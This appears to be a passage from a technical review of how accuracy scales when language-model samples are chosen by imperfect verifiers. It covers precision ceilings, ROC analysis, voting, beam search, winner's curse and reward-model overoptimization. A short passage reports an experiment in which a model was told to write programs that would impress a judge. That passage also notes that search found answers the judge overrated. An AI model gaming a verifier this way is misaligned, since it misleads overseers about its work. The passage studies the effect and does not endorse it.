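
The plateau for a whole benchmark is the average of the problems' separate ceilings. Calculating it from the average solve rate overestimates it whenever t is greater than f and solve rates differ. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a problem with p = 0.6 has a ceiling of 82% and one with p = 0.02 has a ceiling of 6%, so the average is 44%. Putting their average solve rate of 0.31 into the formula gives 57%.

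Accuracy can also rise slowly for a long time if the verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer on many of the problems. In this case, Iyengar's upper bound on the distance to the plateau shrinks only as a power of N, although the true distance may shrink faster. The public tests on CodeContests come close to this case. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against them and found a false-positive rate of zero on most problems but a high rate on a few. The planned configurations showed no plateau, solving 2.9%, 7.1%, 11.0% and 15.3% of problems with budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 units per problem, where one unit covers one sample from an 8-billion-parameter model.

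### Why the curve never falls in this model

The formula assumes that candidates for the same problem are independent and that p, t and f stay fixed for that problem as N grows, though these rates may differ between problems. Iyengar notes that ignoring dependence between candidates, such as duplicated or near-duplicated answers, could bias the formula's predictions, especially at large N.

Under these assumptions, S_N never falls. This is easiest to see for a system that submits the first accepted candidate. If the verifier has accepted one of the first N candidates, another sample doesn't change the submission. If it has rejected all N, the score is zero, so another sample can't lower it. This argument holds even if the candidates are not independent.

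Unless an observed fall is measurement noise, it must therefore have another cause. One possible cause is a different scoring method. In Stroebl and colleagues' tests, the curves bend downwards once wrong submissions are penalized but submitting nothing is not.

Accuracy also depends on what is submitted when the verifier rejects every candidate. Lu and colleagues submitted the last one. In the worked example, a rejected answer is correct 3% of the time, so this rule raises accuracy at N = 1 from 18% to 20% and makes almost no difference at N = 8. Accuracy still never falls as N grows, because accepted answers are more likely to be correct than rejected ones. But if a judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, accuracy starts at p and declines. With p = 0.2, t = 0.3 and f = 0.6, it drops from 20% to 11%.

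The selection method matters most for the declines reported so far. Cobbe et al. and Song et al. favoured the top-rated answers, so a new candidate could replace a correct one that the system would otherwise have submitted.

### Testing the formula on real samples

Iyengar mainly wanted to help people allocate a fixed computing budget. The method, SPLIT, starts with a small labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per problem, and the verifier's verdicts. From these it estimates how solve rates and verifier errors vary across problems. It then uses the success formula to predict the accuracy of each option, such as drawing more samples, mixing in a second model, checking each candidate more often or changing the acceptance threshold, and picks the best one within the budget. On problems outside the pilot, the best version of SPLIT came within about 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight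 in every setting. Each simple rule compared with it, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in one or more settings.

The clearest example of the plateau is Iyengar's simulation of a verifier with chosen error rates, which uses the correctness labels for Brown and colleagues' 10,000 answers per problem. Pass@k kept rising with N, while the accuracy of the submitted answers flattened at the verifier's precision, as the formula predicts. Because the solve rates are real, the result shows that the plateau persists with a realistic mix of easy and hard problems. It can't show that real verifiers behave as the formula assumes, because the simulation generated its verdicts from those same assumptions.

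Predicting results far beyond the pilot is a tougher test of the formula. Iyengar compared the formula with a power law that was fitted to the pilot's accuracy curve and has no built-in ceiling. The errors below are average distances from the measured values, in percentage points.

| What was predicted | Largest N | Error with the formula | Error with a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH and CodeContests, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
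| Accuracy on CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on HumanEval (Python problems), original tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Accuracy on SWE-Bench Verified, language model with a threshold | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Accuracy on SWE-Bench Verified, top-score selection | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Pass@k on MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The formula had lower error than the power law in all four comparisons using accept/reject selection. With a simulated verifier, the power law kept predicting growth after accuracy had flattened. With real test suites, the formula's advantage was less than a point, partly because those verifiers accept few wrong programs, so the plateau has less effect on the curve. The table also slightly overstates the formula's advantage, since Iyengar lists the version judged most suitable for each row. When the method chose between two versions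 automatically, its error was 2.4 points on CodeContests with public tests, 1.7 on HumanEval and 3.5 on SWE-Bench Verified with a threshold, all lower than the power law's.

For top-score selection, Iyengar used a separate formula based on the distribution of the verifier's scores, but it predicted less accurately than the power law. The formula's predictions depended heavily on the few highest scores. Replacing the measured distribution of those scores with a bell curve changed the error at 16 patches from a 5-point overestimate to a 7-point underestimate.

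## When does accuracy fall as more samples are drawn?

As the number of candidates grows, the winner in top-score selection more often has one of the few highest scores. If answers with those scores are wrong more often than answers scored just below them, extra candidates lower accuracy. Accept/reject selection avoids this problem because the verifier's standard for accepting an answer stays fixed, whereas top-score selection in effect raises the standard with every new candidate.

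A reported decline can mean that accuracy itself drops, so that a system answers fewer questions correctly with 1,000 candidates than with 100. It can also mean that a method keeps improving but falls behind a rival that improves faster. Falling behind is a reason to consider the rival method, but only a drop in accuracy is a reason to draw fewer samples.

### A verifier that is wrong at the top

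Iyengar gives an exact formula for top-score accuracy. Take one of N independent candidates. It wins with a correct answer if it is correct, which has probability p, and if each of the other N − 1 candidates scores lower. Call its score Y, and let H(Y) be the probability that a random candidate scores below Y. All the others then score lower with probability H(Y)^(N − 1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so

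P_N = N × p × E[H(Y)^(N − 1)],

where E means the average over the scores of correct candidates. This is the V-STaR formula with an unlimited supply of candidates in place of a fixed pool.

Coarse scores produce ties, which Iyengar handles by sorting the scores into bins. The winner comes from the highest bin that contains a candidate and is correct with probability equal to that bin's precision. Accuracy is therefore an average of the bins' precisions, weighted by how often each bin is the highest one occupied.

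Suppose that a verifier gives only three scores, and that 100 typical answers to one problem look like this:

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 68 | 70 | 3% |
| Middle | 17 | 8 | 25 | 68% |
| Top | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% |

This verifier's scores are mostly informative. It gives a low score to 68 of the 80 wrong answers and to only 2 of the 20 correct ones. Only its top score is uninformative. It gives that score to 4 of the wrong answers and 1 of the correct ones, which is 5% of each group, so a top score is no evidence that an answer is correct.

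The next table compares top-score selection with accept/reject selection that accepts any middle or top score. All figures are percentages.

| Samples (N) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@N | 20 | 59 | 83 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| At least one top score | 5 | 19 | 34 | 56 | 96 | 100 |
| Accuracy, top-score selection | 20 | 43 | 48 | 41 | 22 | 20 |
| Accuracy, accept/reject selection | 18 | 46 | 57 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

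Extra candidates help at first because they reduce the probability that every answer has a low score, from 70% with one candidate to 6% with eight. Accuracy peaks at seven candidates. After that, another sample mainly raises the chance that some answer has a top score and is chosen over a middle-scoring answer that was more likely to be correct. With 64 candidates, a top score is almost always present, and the chosen answer is correct about one time in five.

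As more samples are drawn, the accuracy of top-score selection approaches the precision of the highest bin, while the accuracy of accept/reject selection approaches the average precision of all answers above the threshold. Either limit can be higher. If the top bin held four correct answers and one wrong one, top-score accuracy would approach 80%, which is higher than accept/reject selection could reach. If it held only wrong answers, top-score accuracy would fall towards zero, below the 20% that the model achieves with one sample.

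### The verifier's ROC curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is a standard way to describe a scoring verifier. It plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The strictest thresholds are at the bottom left, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, and the loosest are at the top right, where it accepts everything. In the three-bin example, accepting only top scores gives a false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 5%. Accepting middle scores as well raises these rates to 15% and 90%.

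Each score multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the slope of its segment of the curve, just as the ratio of true- to false-positive rate did for the judge with 100 answers. The slope is 1 for a top score (from the origin to the first point) and 8.5 for a middle score (from the first point to the second). The starting odds are 20 to 80, so an answer with a top score still has a 20% chance of being correct, while one with a middle score has a 68% chance.

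Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the slope at the strict end sets the limit of top-score selection. If the curve leaves the origin with slope m, accuracy approaches

m × p / (m × p + 1 − p).

If some threshold lets through correct answers and no wrong ones, accuracy approaches 100%. The same work gives the accuracy at every N as an integral over the curve:

Suppose a model draws N independent samples, each correct with probability p, and returns the one it scores highest, with no ties. The probability that the returned sample is correct is P_N = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N − 1) dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)) and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Here F is the fraction of incorrect samples that score above a given threshold, T(F) is the fraction of correct samples that score above the same threshold, and ψ(F) is the probability that a random sample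 scores below it.

This is 1 minus the chance that a wrong candidate wins. F is the false-positive rate when the threshold is set at the wrong candidate's score, and it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. T(F) is the true-positive rate at the same threshold, so ψ(F) is the chance that another candidate scores lower.

Dorner and colleagues use the integral to show that accuracy never falls as N grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as the threshold loosens. With a concave curve, a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be correct. The three-bin verifier's curve is not concave, since its slope rises from 1 to 8.5. A benchmark's accuracy is the average over its problems, so if candidates are independent, a real fall implies a non-concave curve on at least some of them. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained, whose accuracy fell after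 400 solutions per problem, must therefore have had problems on which its highest scores were weaker evidence of correctness than slightly lower ones.

A single ROC curve for a whole benchmark can hide this. Verifiers tend to score answers to easy problems higher, which raises the pooled curve but doesn't help them choose among answers to the same problem. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar found an area under the curve of 0.79 when the problems were pooled and 0.75 within a problem.

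The area under the curve is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, counting a tie as half. For a given single-sample accuracy, it determines the gain from one sample to two. In the three-bin example, the area is 0.86 and best-of-2 accuracy is 31%, a gain of 11 points compared with 16 for a perfect verifier. Accuracy can still fall at large N when the area is high, because the bad top bin affects only a small part of the curve.

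For the same reason, accuracy with few samples doesn't reliably predict accuracy with many. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a verifier's accuracy would level off below 100%, then for any finite stretch of its curve there are two other verifiers with almost identical accuracy over that stretch, one whose accuracy eventually falls to zero and one whose accuracy rises to 100%. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is a wrong answer that gets a perfect score. With up to 100 candidates, such an answer turns up at most 1% of the time and hardly changes the curve, but with 100,000 it is almost certain to turn up and be selected. If the ROC curve is known to be concave, accuracy can't fall this way, but it may or may not climb to 100%.

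Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, which generated answers to GSM8K and MATH problems and scored them from 0 to 10. They usually averaged five scores per answer to reduce ties. For a few questions, they drew 1,000 answers each, estimated each verifier's ROC curve, and used it to predict best-of-n accuracy, which came out close to the simulated results. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost the same accuracy up to three candidates and then diverged, consistent with the different slopes of their ROC curves at strict thresholds. Over the whole GSM8K test set, a verifier with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion with few samples but not with many.

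They also studied rejection sampling, which is accept/reject selection with no limit on the number of candidates. When the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as top-score selection with the same average number of samples, and the two approach the same limit as the threshold tightens. The three-bin curve isn't concave, but rejection sampling still does well on it if the threshold is right. Accepting a middle or top score takes 3.3 samples on average and gives 60% accuracy, which top-score selection never reaches. Accepting only a top score takes 20 samples on average and gives 20%. This drop in accuracy at a stricter threshold is a likely reason why Song and colleagues found that their models' gains peaked and then fell as they filtered more strictly.

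Accuracy behaves differently when the verifier gives each answer a fixed yes-or-no verdict. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) treats selection as moving probability, at the lowest transport cost, from the distribution of answers the model produces to the most accurate distribution within a certain distance of it. That distance limits how much more often selection may submit an answer than the model would by itself. If a fraction p = 0.2 of the model's answers are correct, submitting only correct answers means submitting each of them five times as often.

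As Mukherjee and colleagues relax this limit, the shortfall from the target goes through three regimes. It first grows, because the target improves faster than selection with an imperfect verifier. Once the target reaches perfect accuracy, the shortfall can shrink if the verifier is accurate enough. After that it stays constant. For a system that submits the first accepted answer, the constant is

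(1 − p) × (1 − p × J / s),

where J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate and s is the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate. The judge in the 100-answer example has J = 0.6 and s = 0.42, so the shortfall is 57%, which is the distance from its precision ceiling to 100%.

### Noise and the winner's curse

A verifier can make many errors without causing a decline. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) consider answers that vary in quality instead of being right or wrong. They assume that true quality and the verifier's score both follow bell curves, with correlation ρ between them. With both measured in standard deviations above the average, the expected quality of the highest-scoring answer is ρ times its expected score.

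The highest of 4 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 16 is 1.77 above it. With ρ = 0.5, the selected candidate's expected quality is about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean for n = 4 and about 0.9 for n = 16. Quality keeps improving as n grows, but half as fast as with a perfect verifier. In Reddy and Karmakar's simulation with 4,096 candidates, a verifier with ρ = 0.5 achieved 50.2% of the perfect verifier's gain.

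For large N, a verifier with correlation ρ needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect verifier with N, which is N^4 when ρ = 0.5. Reddy and Karmakar caution that this formula overstates the number needed at small budgets, by up to 24 times for N of 16 or less. Quality falls relative to what a perfect verifier achieves, but it keeps rising in absolute terms as more samples are drawn.

The winner's score is misleading even so. Its score of 1.77 is twice its expected quality of 0.89, because a candidate that wins has usually had some luck with the verifier. The statistical name for this is the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate its size for systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version that scores best on a small set of questions. If real differences account for a share h² of the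 variance in the candidates' scores, and the rest is noise that is independent between them, the winner's lead over the average candidate overstates its real lead by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and κ is the expected maximum from the bell curve. Suppose that σ is 10 points and half of the variance is real. The best of 4 candidates then appears to be 10 points ahead of the average and is really 5 ahead. The best of 16 appears to be 18 ahead and is really 9 ahead. The overstatement and the real lead grow together.

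Hu and Tang measured the curse with Qwen models that wrote four new versions of their instructions in each round. Hu and Tang also scored every version on 600 further questions to estimate its real quality. When the selection set had 16 questions, the winner's real lead over the average version was between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead, depending on the model and task. Over full runs, the final score exceeded accuracy on the further questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Full runs reuse the same questions in every round, which adds errors that a single best-of-n selection would not have. The basic effect still applies to best-of-n, so a rise in the average winning score as n grows is poor evidence that accuracy is rising.

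### When the errors decide the winner

The reassuring result for noisy verifiers depends on the errors having thin tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what happens when the tails are heavier. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The paper models the verifier's score as the sum of true quality V and an error X, and examines how good the answers are when only those scoring above some high threshold are accepted.

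A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the error X is light-tailed, a very high total most likely means that both the error and the quality V are high, so a stricter threshold brings better answers. When X is heavy-tailed, a very high total usually comes from an enormous error, and the quality is about average. Selection helps at first, but Kwa and colleagues prove that if X is independent of V and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of the accepted answers falls back to that of a random pick as the threshold rises. If X is instead light-tailed, with a tail that shrinks fast enough, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

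Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model looked like a bell curve. So did the Pythia-based model's scores for random strings of tokens, but Starling's scores for such strings were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would score highly. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340), which is too low for it to appear in any realistic number of samples.

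This evidence is about total scores, so it supports light-tailed errors only indirectly. A model that marks answers out of ten, or gives a probability of correctness, also cannot make the very large errors that the heavy-tailed result requires. Yet the three-bin verifier has only three possible scores, and its accuracy still falls by more than half. Its errors are systematic, because being wrong makes some answers more likely to get a top score than their quality justifies. Kwa and colleagues assume that errors are independent of quality, but acknowledge that this probably fails in practice.

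When answers are simply right or wrong, accuracy can fall with more samples even if the scores have light tails. Suppose that correct answers' scores follow a bell curve centred on 1 and wrong answers' scores follow one centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. A higher score is then always stronger evidence that an answer is correct, and accuracy approaches 100% as n grows. But the wrong answers' scores might have a standard deviation of 1.5, perhaps because most wrong answers are obviously bad and a few are very persuasive. A score of 2 is then still 2.2 times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, but a score of 5 is almost eight times as common among wrong answers, so accuracy eventually falls towards zero.

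Reward models show a similar decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised answers against a fixed, learned reward model. The reward model's score kept rising, while a separate measure used to represent true quality rose to a peak and then fell. This effect, which they named overoptimization, appears both when a system selects among samples and when developers train a model on the score. One reason, according to Dorner and colleagues, is that as the penalty for drifting from the original model shrinks to zero, training on a yes-or-no reward leads to the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling with that reward.

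Reddy and Karmakar reproduced the pattern in an experiment small enough to check every answer. Candidates were short programs built from six operations, such as adding one or squaring, and a program's true quality was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. One verifier ran the programs. The other was a statistical model, trained on 1,000 labelled programs per task, that predicted quality from which operations a program contained. With a single sample, quality was 0.079 in both cases. Selecting with the first verifier raised quality steadily to 0.83 at 2,048 candidates. With the second, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, even though the verifier's scores kept rising.

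In a larger version with about ten billion possible programs, quality under the learned verifier levelled off without falling. Its performance relative to a perfect verifier still dropped, to 0.32 at 4,096 candidates. The same kind of verifier therefore caused an absolute decline in one setting and only a relative one in another. Its correlation with true quality also did not predict how well it would perform. Some language-model judges did much better than their correlation of about 0.12 implied, achieving 74% of a perfect verifier's value at 32 candidates because they ranked the best programs well.

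Selection can favor overrated samples even when the model isn't trying to fool the verifier. When Reddy and Karmakar instructed a model to write programs that would impress the judge, the judge's scores did not rise. But searching through programs the model had written honestly was enough to find some that the judge greatly overrated.

### Voting for the wrong answer

Majority voting can also lower accuracy. It is top-score selection in which an answer's score is the number of candidates that agree with it. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of votes grows, benchmark accuracy approaches the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct, a limit they call the modal ceiling. On a problem where the most common answer is wrong, voting accuracy falls to zero while pass@k rises to 100%.

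Accuracy can rise and then fall on a benchmark that contains both kinds of problem. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 90% of the time and another 40% of the time, and its wrong answers to each problem are all the same. The table shows how often voting gives the correct answer.

| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | 90 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Harder problem | 40 | 35 | 32 | 21 | 2 |
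| Average | 65 | 66 | 65 | 61 | 51 |

Accuracy on the easier problem has little room to improve and levels off within a few votes. Accuracy on the harder one falls slowly, so the average peaks at three votes and then declines to 50%. Bay and Yearick point out that earlier work had measured voting curves that rose and then fell, and had attributed this to a mixture of easy and hard problems.

Their own curves level off. They used a public set of 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each of 500 MATH problems. Voting raised accuracy from about 27% with a single answer to 45%, and nearly all of this gain came within the first 64 votes. At least one of the 256 answers was correct on 88% of the problems (pass@256). The most common answer was wrong on 55% of the problems, including many that the model sometimes answered correctly, so accuracy on some problems must have fallen as votes were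 added. Gains on other problems made up for these losses.

Voting did this well because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. The model answered correctly more than half of the time on only 20% of the problems. On another 25%, the correct answer got less than half of the votes but still more than any single wrong answer. This would not happen on two-option questions or on problems with one especially tempting mistake.

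### Search that throws away correct solutions

A verifier can also guide a solution as the model writes it. In step-level beam search, the model writes many possible first steps, the verifier scores them, and only the highest-scoring few continue to the next step. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared this search with ordinary repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. They trained two kinds of verifier, one that predicts the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer and one that judges whether each step is correct.

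The search was far more accurate than repeated sampling for small numbers of solutions and less accurate for large ones. On GSM8K, with the verifier that judges steps, the search led by over 20 points at one solution, had lost its lead by 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, with the other verifier, repeated sampling overtook the search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. This gap at 32 solutions grew with difficulty, from 3 points on the easiest MATH problems to 24 on the hardest.

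These are mostly declines relative to repeated sampling. The search kept improving as the number of completed solutions grew, but more slowly. The declines are in pass@k, because Yu and colleagues did not have the verifier choose one completed solution to submit. The comparison also favours repeated sampling, because any correct answer it produces counts as a success. It doesn't show that repeated sampling followed by selection with the same verifier would beat the search, since that selection could also fail.

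Yu and colleagues found an absolute decline in one of their tests. They kept the number of surviving paths at 8 and increased the number of partial solutions from which the verifier chose them. This did not improve pass@k and in some settings lowered it. As in the top-score decline, a larger group gives the verifier more wrong paths to rank above the right ones. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches they examined with the verifier that predicts final success, the search had at some step produced at least one promising partial solution and discarded all such solutions.

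During a search, the verifier also has many chances to discard every good path. If it keeps at least one good path 95% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, a good path survives all ten steps of a ten-step solution only about 60% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* finds that seemingly harmless verifier errors can grow during generation until standard methods fail badly. When a verifier selects among finished answers, it chooses only once, with every correct solution still in the pool.

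## How do task difficulty and model strength affect the share of accepted answers that are wrong?

On a single problem, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is one minus the precision ceiling, so it doesn't change as the model draws more samples. Across a benchmark, though, answers accepted after many attempts are wrong more often, because the verifier usually accepts an answer to an easy problem within a few attempts and the remaining problems are mostly hard.

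### Why late acceptances are less reliable

Rao and colleagues write the share of accepted answers that are wrong as

(1 − p) × f / (p + (1 − p) × f),

which is one minus precision for a verifier that accepts every correct answer. As before, p is the chance that an answer is correct and f is the false-positive rate. If f is 0.25, the share is 4% on a problem with p = 0.87 and 63% on one with p = 0.13.

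Stroebl and colleagues use those values in a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of Python problems. They count a problem as easy if Llama solves it at least half of the time. By this standard, 58% of the problems are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The table gives the resulting percentages for a system that submits the first accepted answer.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
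|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems still open before this attempt | 100 | 33 | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Hard problems among those still open | 42 | 83 | 97 | >99 | >99 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted on this attempt | 16 | 42 | 58 | 62 | 62 |
| Problems with a correct submission so far | 56 | 64 | 67 | 69 | 70 |
| Problems with a wrong submission so far | 11 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 25 |

The verifier rejects 65% of answers to hard problems and only 10% of answers to easy ones, so each rejection multiplies the odds that a problem is hard by 6.7. By the third attempt, nearly all the problems still without an accepted answer are hard, and the share of newly accepted answers that are wrong approaches 63%, the share for hard problems. Earlier rejections don't make the next answer to a given problem worse, because the draws are independent.

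Rao and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a study of training data. In the method they examine, a model answers each problem N times, and training uses pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Raising N adds problems on which the model's first few answers all failed. If one of the N answers to such a problem passes, the natural estimate of the pass rate is 1/N, and subtracting the passes expected from false positives gives an estimate of p. With f = 5%, the estimated wrong share is 16% for N = 4, 47% for N = 10 and 100% for N = 20, where false positives alone would explain the single pass.

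The 100% figure is an artefact of using a single best guess for p. Rao and colleagues therefore also treat p as unknown, with every value equally likely at the start, and prove that the expected wrong share still rises with every increase in N. Their argument works for any starting beliefs about p, because an extra failure shifts belief towards lower values.

This result assumes that the false-positive rate is the same for every problem, but real verifiers' rates vary. Iyengar found that a language model judging software patches was more lenient on easy issues. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rates at which eight language-model judges accepted correct and wrong answers both varied with difficulty. A verifier that is stricter on hard problems slows the rise in the wrong share, but it would have to be much stricter to cancel it. Between a problem with p = 0.9 and one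 with p = 0.1, the odds that an answer is wrong rise from 1:9 to 9:1. To keep the wrong share equal, the ratio of false-positive to true-positive rate would have to be 81 times lower on the harder problem.

### What human checks found

Rao and colleagues tested the prediction by having three mathematicians with PhDs read accepted answers. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers per problem, and the verifier accepted any answer whose final result matched the reference. The researchers sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed before it had at least one accepted and one rejected answer. The mathematicians read 100 accepted answers from each group, one mathematician per answer, without knowing which group it came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each group. The table shows the percentage of accepted answers that each judge rejected.

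| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is too large for that. The groups exclude problems on which both of the first two answers passed, so the easiest problems are missing.

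The final result matched the reference in every case here, so "wrong" mostly means that the experts found the reasoning unsound or incomplete. In a related example, one answer reached the right decimal through several lines of gibberish. The numbers therefore don't carry over to a verifier that sees no reference and must also judge the final result, but they do give some idea of how a language model performs as a judge. The two models were instructed to fail any solution that didn't convince them, yet they rejected at most about half as many answers as the experts did.

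*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* reports an older check with a similar result. The researchers read their 62-billion-parameter model's answers to 20 MATH questions at each of five difficulty levels. Among answers with the correct final result, the share with faulty reasoning was below 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, though it did not rise at every level and each figure is based on a handful of solutions. For problems where a majority vote had failed and only one of 256 samples had the right result, they estimated that 30% of those right results came from faulty reasoning.

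Rao and colleagues also tested the effect of extra attempts when the reference answer is wrong. They replaced the correct answer with 0 for 20% of the training problems and counted how often Llama 3.1 8B matched the false answer. This happened in 4.3% of cases with 2 attempts and in 28.1% with 16. A constant 2.2% chance per attempt would give 4.3% and 30%, so extra attempts can explain the increase without any change in the model or the verifier. The chance that at least one wrong answer passes rises with n, just as pass@k does.

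### Unit tests as the verifier

The most thorough study of wrong accepted answers uses code, where a larger set of tests can approximate whether an answer is correct. Stroebl and colleagues first posted it in 2024, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. The original unit tests served as the verifier. Programs were then judged correct or incorrect using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems.

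They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. For Cohere's Command Light, which often produced no passing program, they drew 1,000 on HumanEval. They removed problems on which the two sets of tests contradicted each other. They also removed MBPP problems on which every passing program from every model failed the extended tests, since those tests were probably at fault. This left 150 problems from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP.

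The programs that passed only the original tests were often nearly right. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted each to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the mistake never showed. Another sorted a list of number words correctly but dropped any duplicates. Others failed on an empty input or ran too slowly on a large one.

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. This share fell almost linearly as single-sample accuracy rose, on both HumanEval and MBPP and across several model families. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and the relationship was steeper on these problems alone.

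The paper's main conclusion is that a weaker model can never catch up to a stronger one by sampling more if the stronger model's accuracy with one sample is higher than the weaker model's precision ceiling. On both benchmarks, the weakest models were less accurate with unlimited samples than GPT-4o was with one.

The estimates are least certain for the weakest models. Command Light had no passing program on a substantial fraction of the problems even after 1,000 samples, and nobody knows what share of its eventual passes would be correct. Stroebl and colleagues calculated bounds by assuming that either all or none of them would be. The lower bound, which assumes none, is probably closer to the truth because these are the hardest problems for the model.

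A developer who measured accuracy with the original tests would see none of this, because every accepted program would count as correct.

### Charging for wrong answers

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong submission does harm. For each HumanEval problem, the system sampled up to K programs and submitted the first that passed. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost C points, and submitting nothing scored 0. They tried values of C from 0 to 8 and averaged the reward over 1,000 random orderings of the same 200 programs.

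When the penalty C for a wrong program was 4, the best number of samples K was 5 or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main test. Above the best K, the added penalties from wrong programs outweighed the added gains from correct ones. When C was high enough, the best K was zero, meaning it was best not to answer. In the two-group model, fitted to each language model on HumanEval, this was true for almost all of them at C = 10.

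When to stop depends on w, the share of wrong answers among the next ones the verifier would accept. Another accepted answer gains 1 − w on average and loses C × w, so a further attempt is worthwhile only while w is below 1/(1 + C). That limit is 50% when C = 1 and 20% when C = 4. In the two-group example, w is 16% on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third, so it is best to stop after two attempts when C = 1 and after one when C = 4.

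These declines are in reward, not accuracy. When C = 0, the reward is the accuracy of the submitted answers, and it never falls. In the two-group example, correct submissions rise from 56% to 70% of problems over five attempts, while wrong submissions rise from 11% to 25%. The extra correct answers may be worth the extra wrong ones if someone will check the program anyway, but they may not be if the code goes straight into a security-sensitive system. Stroebl and colleagues offer no evidence about which value of C is realistic for any particular application.

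The best K also varied between models, and the study found no explanation. The share of wrong answers rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile for them when C was low. One possible reason is that a strong model solves the easy problems almost at once, leaving only hard ones, while a weaker model needs more attempts to solve the easy ones.

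The verdicts came from a fixed set of tests, not from a language model. The tests treat every program alike, whoever wrote it, and here they never rejected a correct program. The sizes of the effects are specific to these tests and models.

### Stronger models' wrong answers pass more often

Iyengar's results seem to contradict those of Stroebl and colleagues. He used their released programs to measure how often a wrong HumanEval program passes the original tests. The rate rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between this rate and single-sample accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP. The three models tested on CodeContests ranked in the same order by both measures.

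Iyengar describes this as a replication of the earlier finding, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the false-positive rate. A stronger model can have a higher false-positive rate and still have a smaller share of wrong answers among those accepted, because it writes far fewer wrong answers.

The next table combines Iyengar's two rates with single-sample accuracies of 10% and 90%, chosen for illustration. The verifier accepts every correct answer.

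| Out of 1,000 answers | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
| Chance that a wrong answer passes | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 13.5 | 31 |
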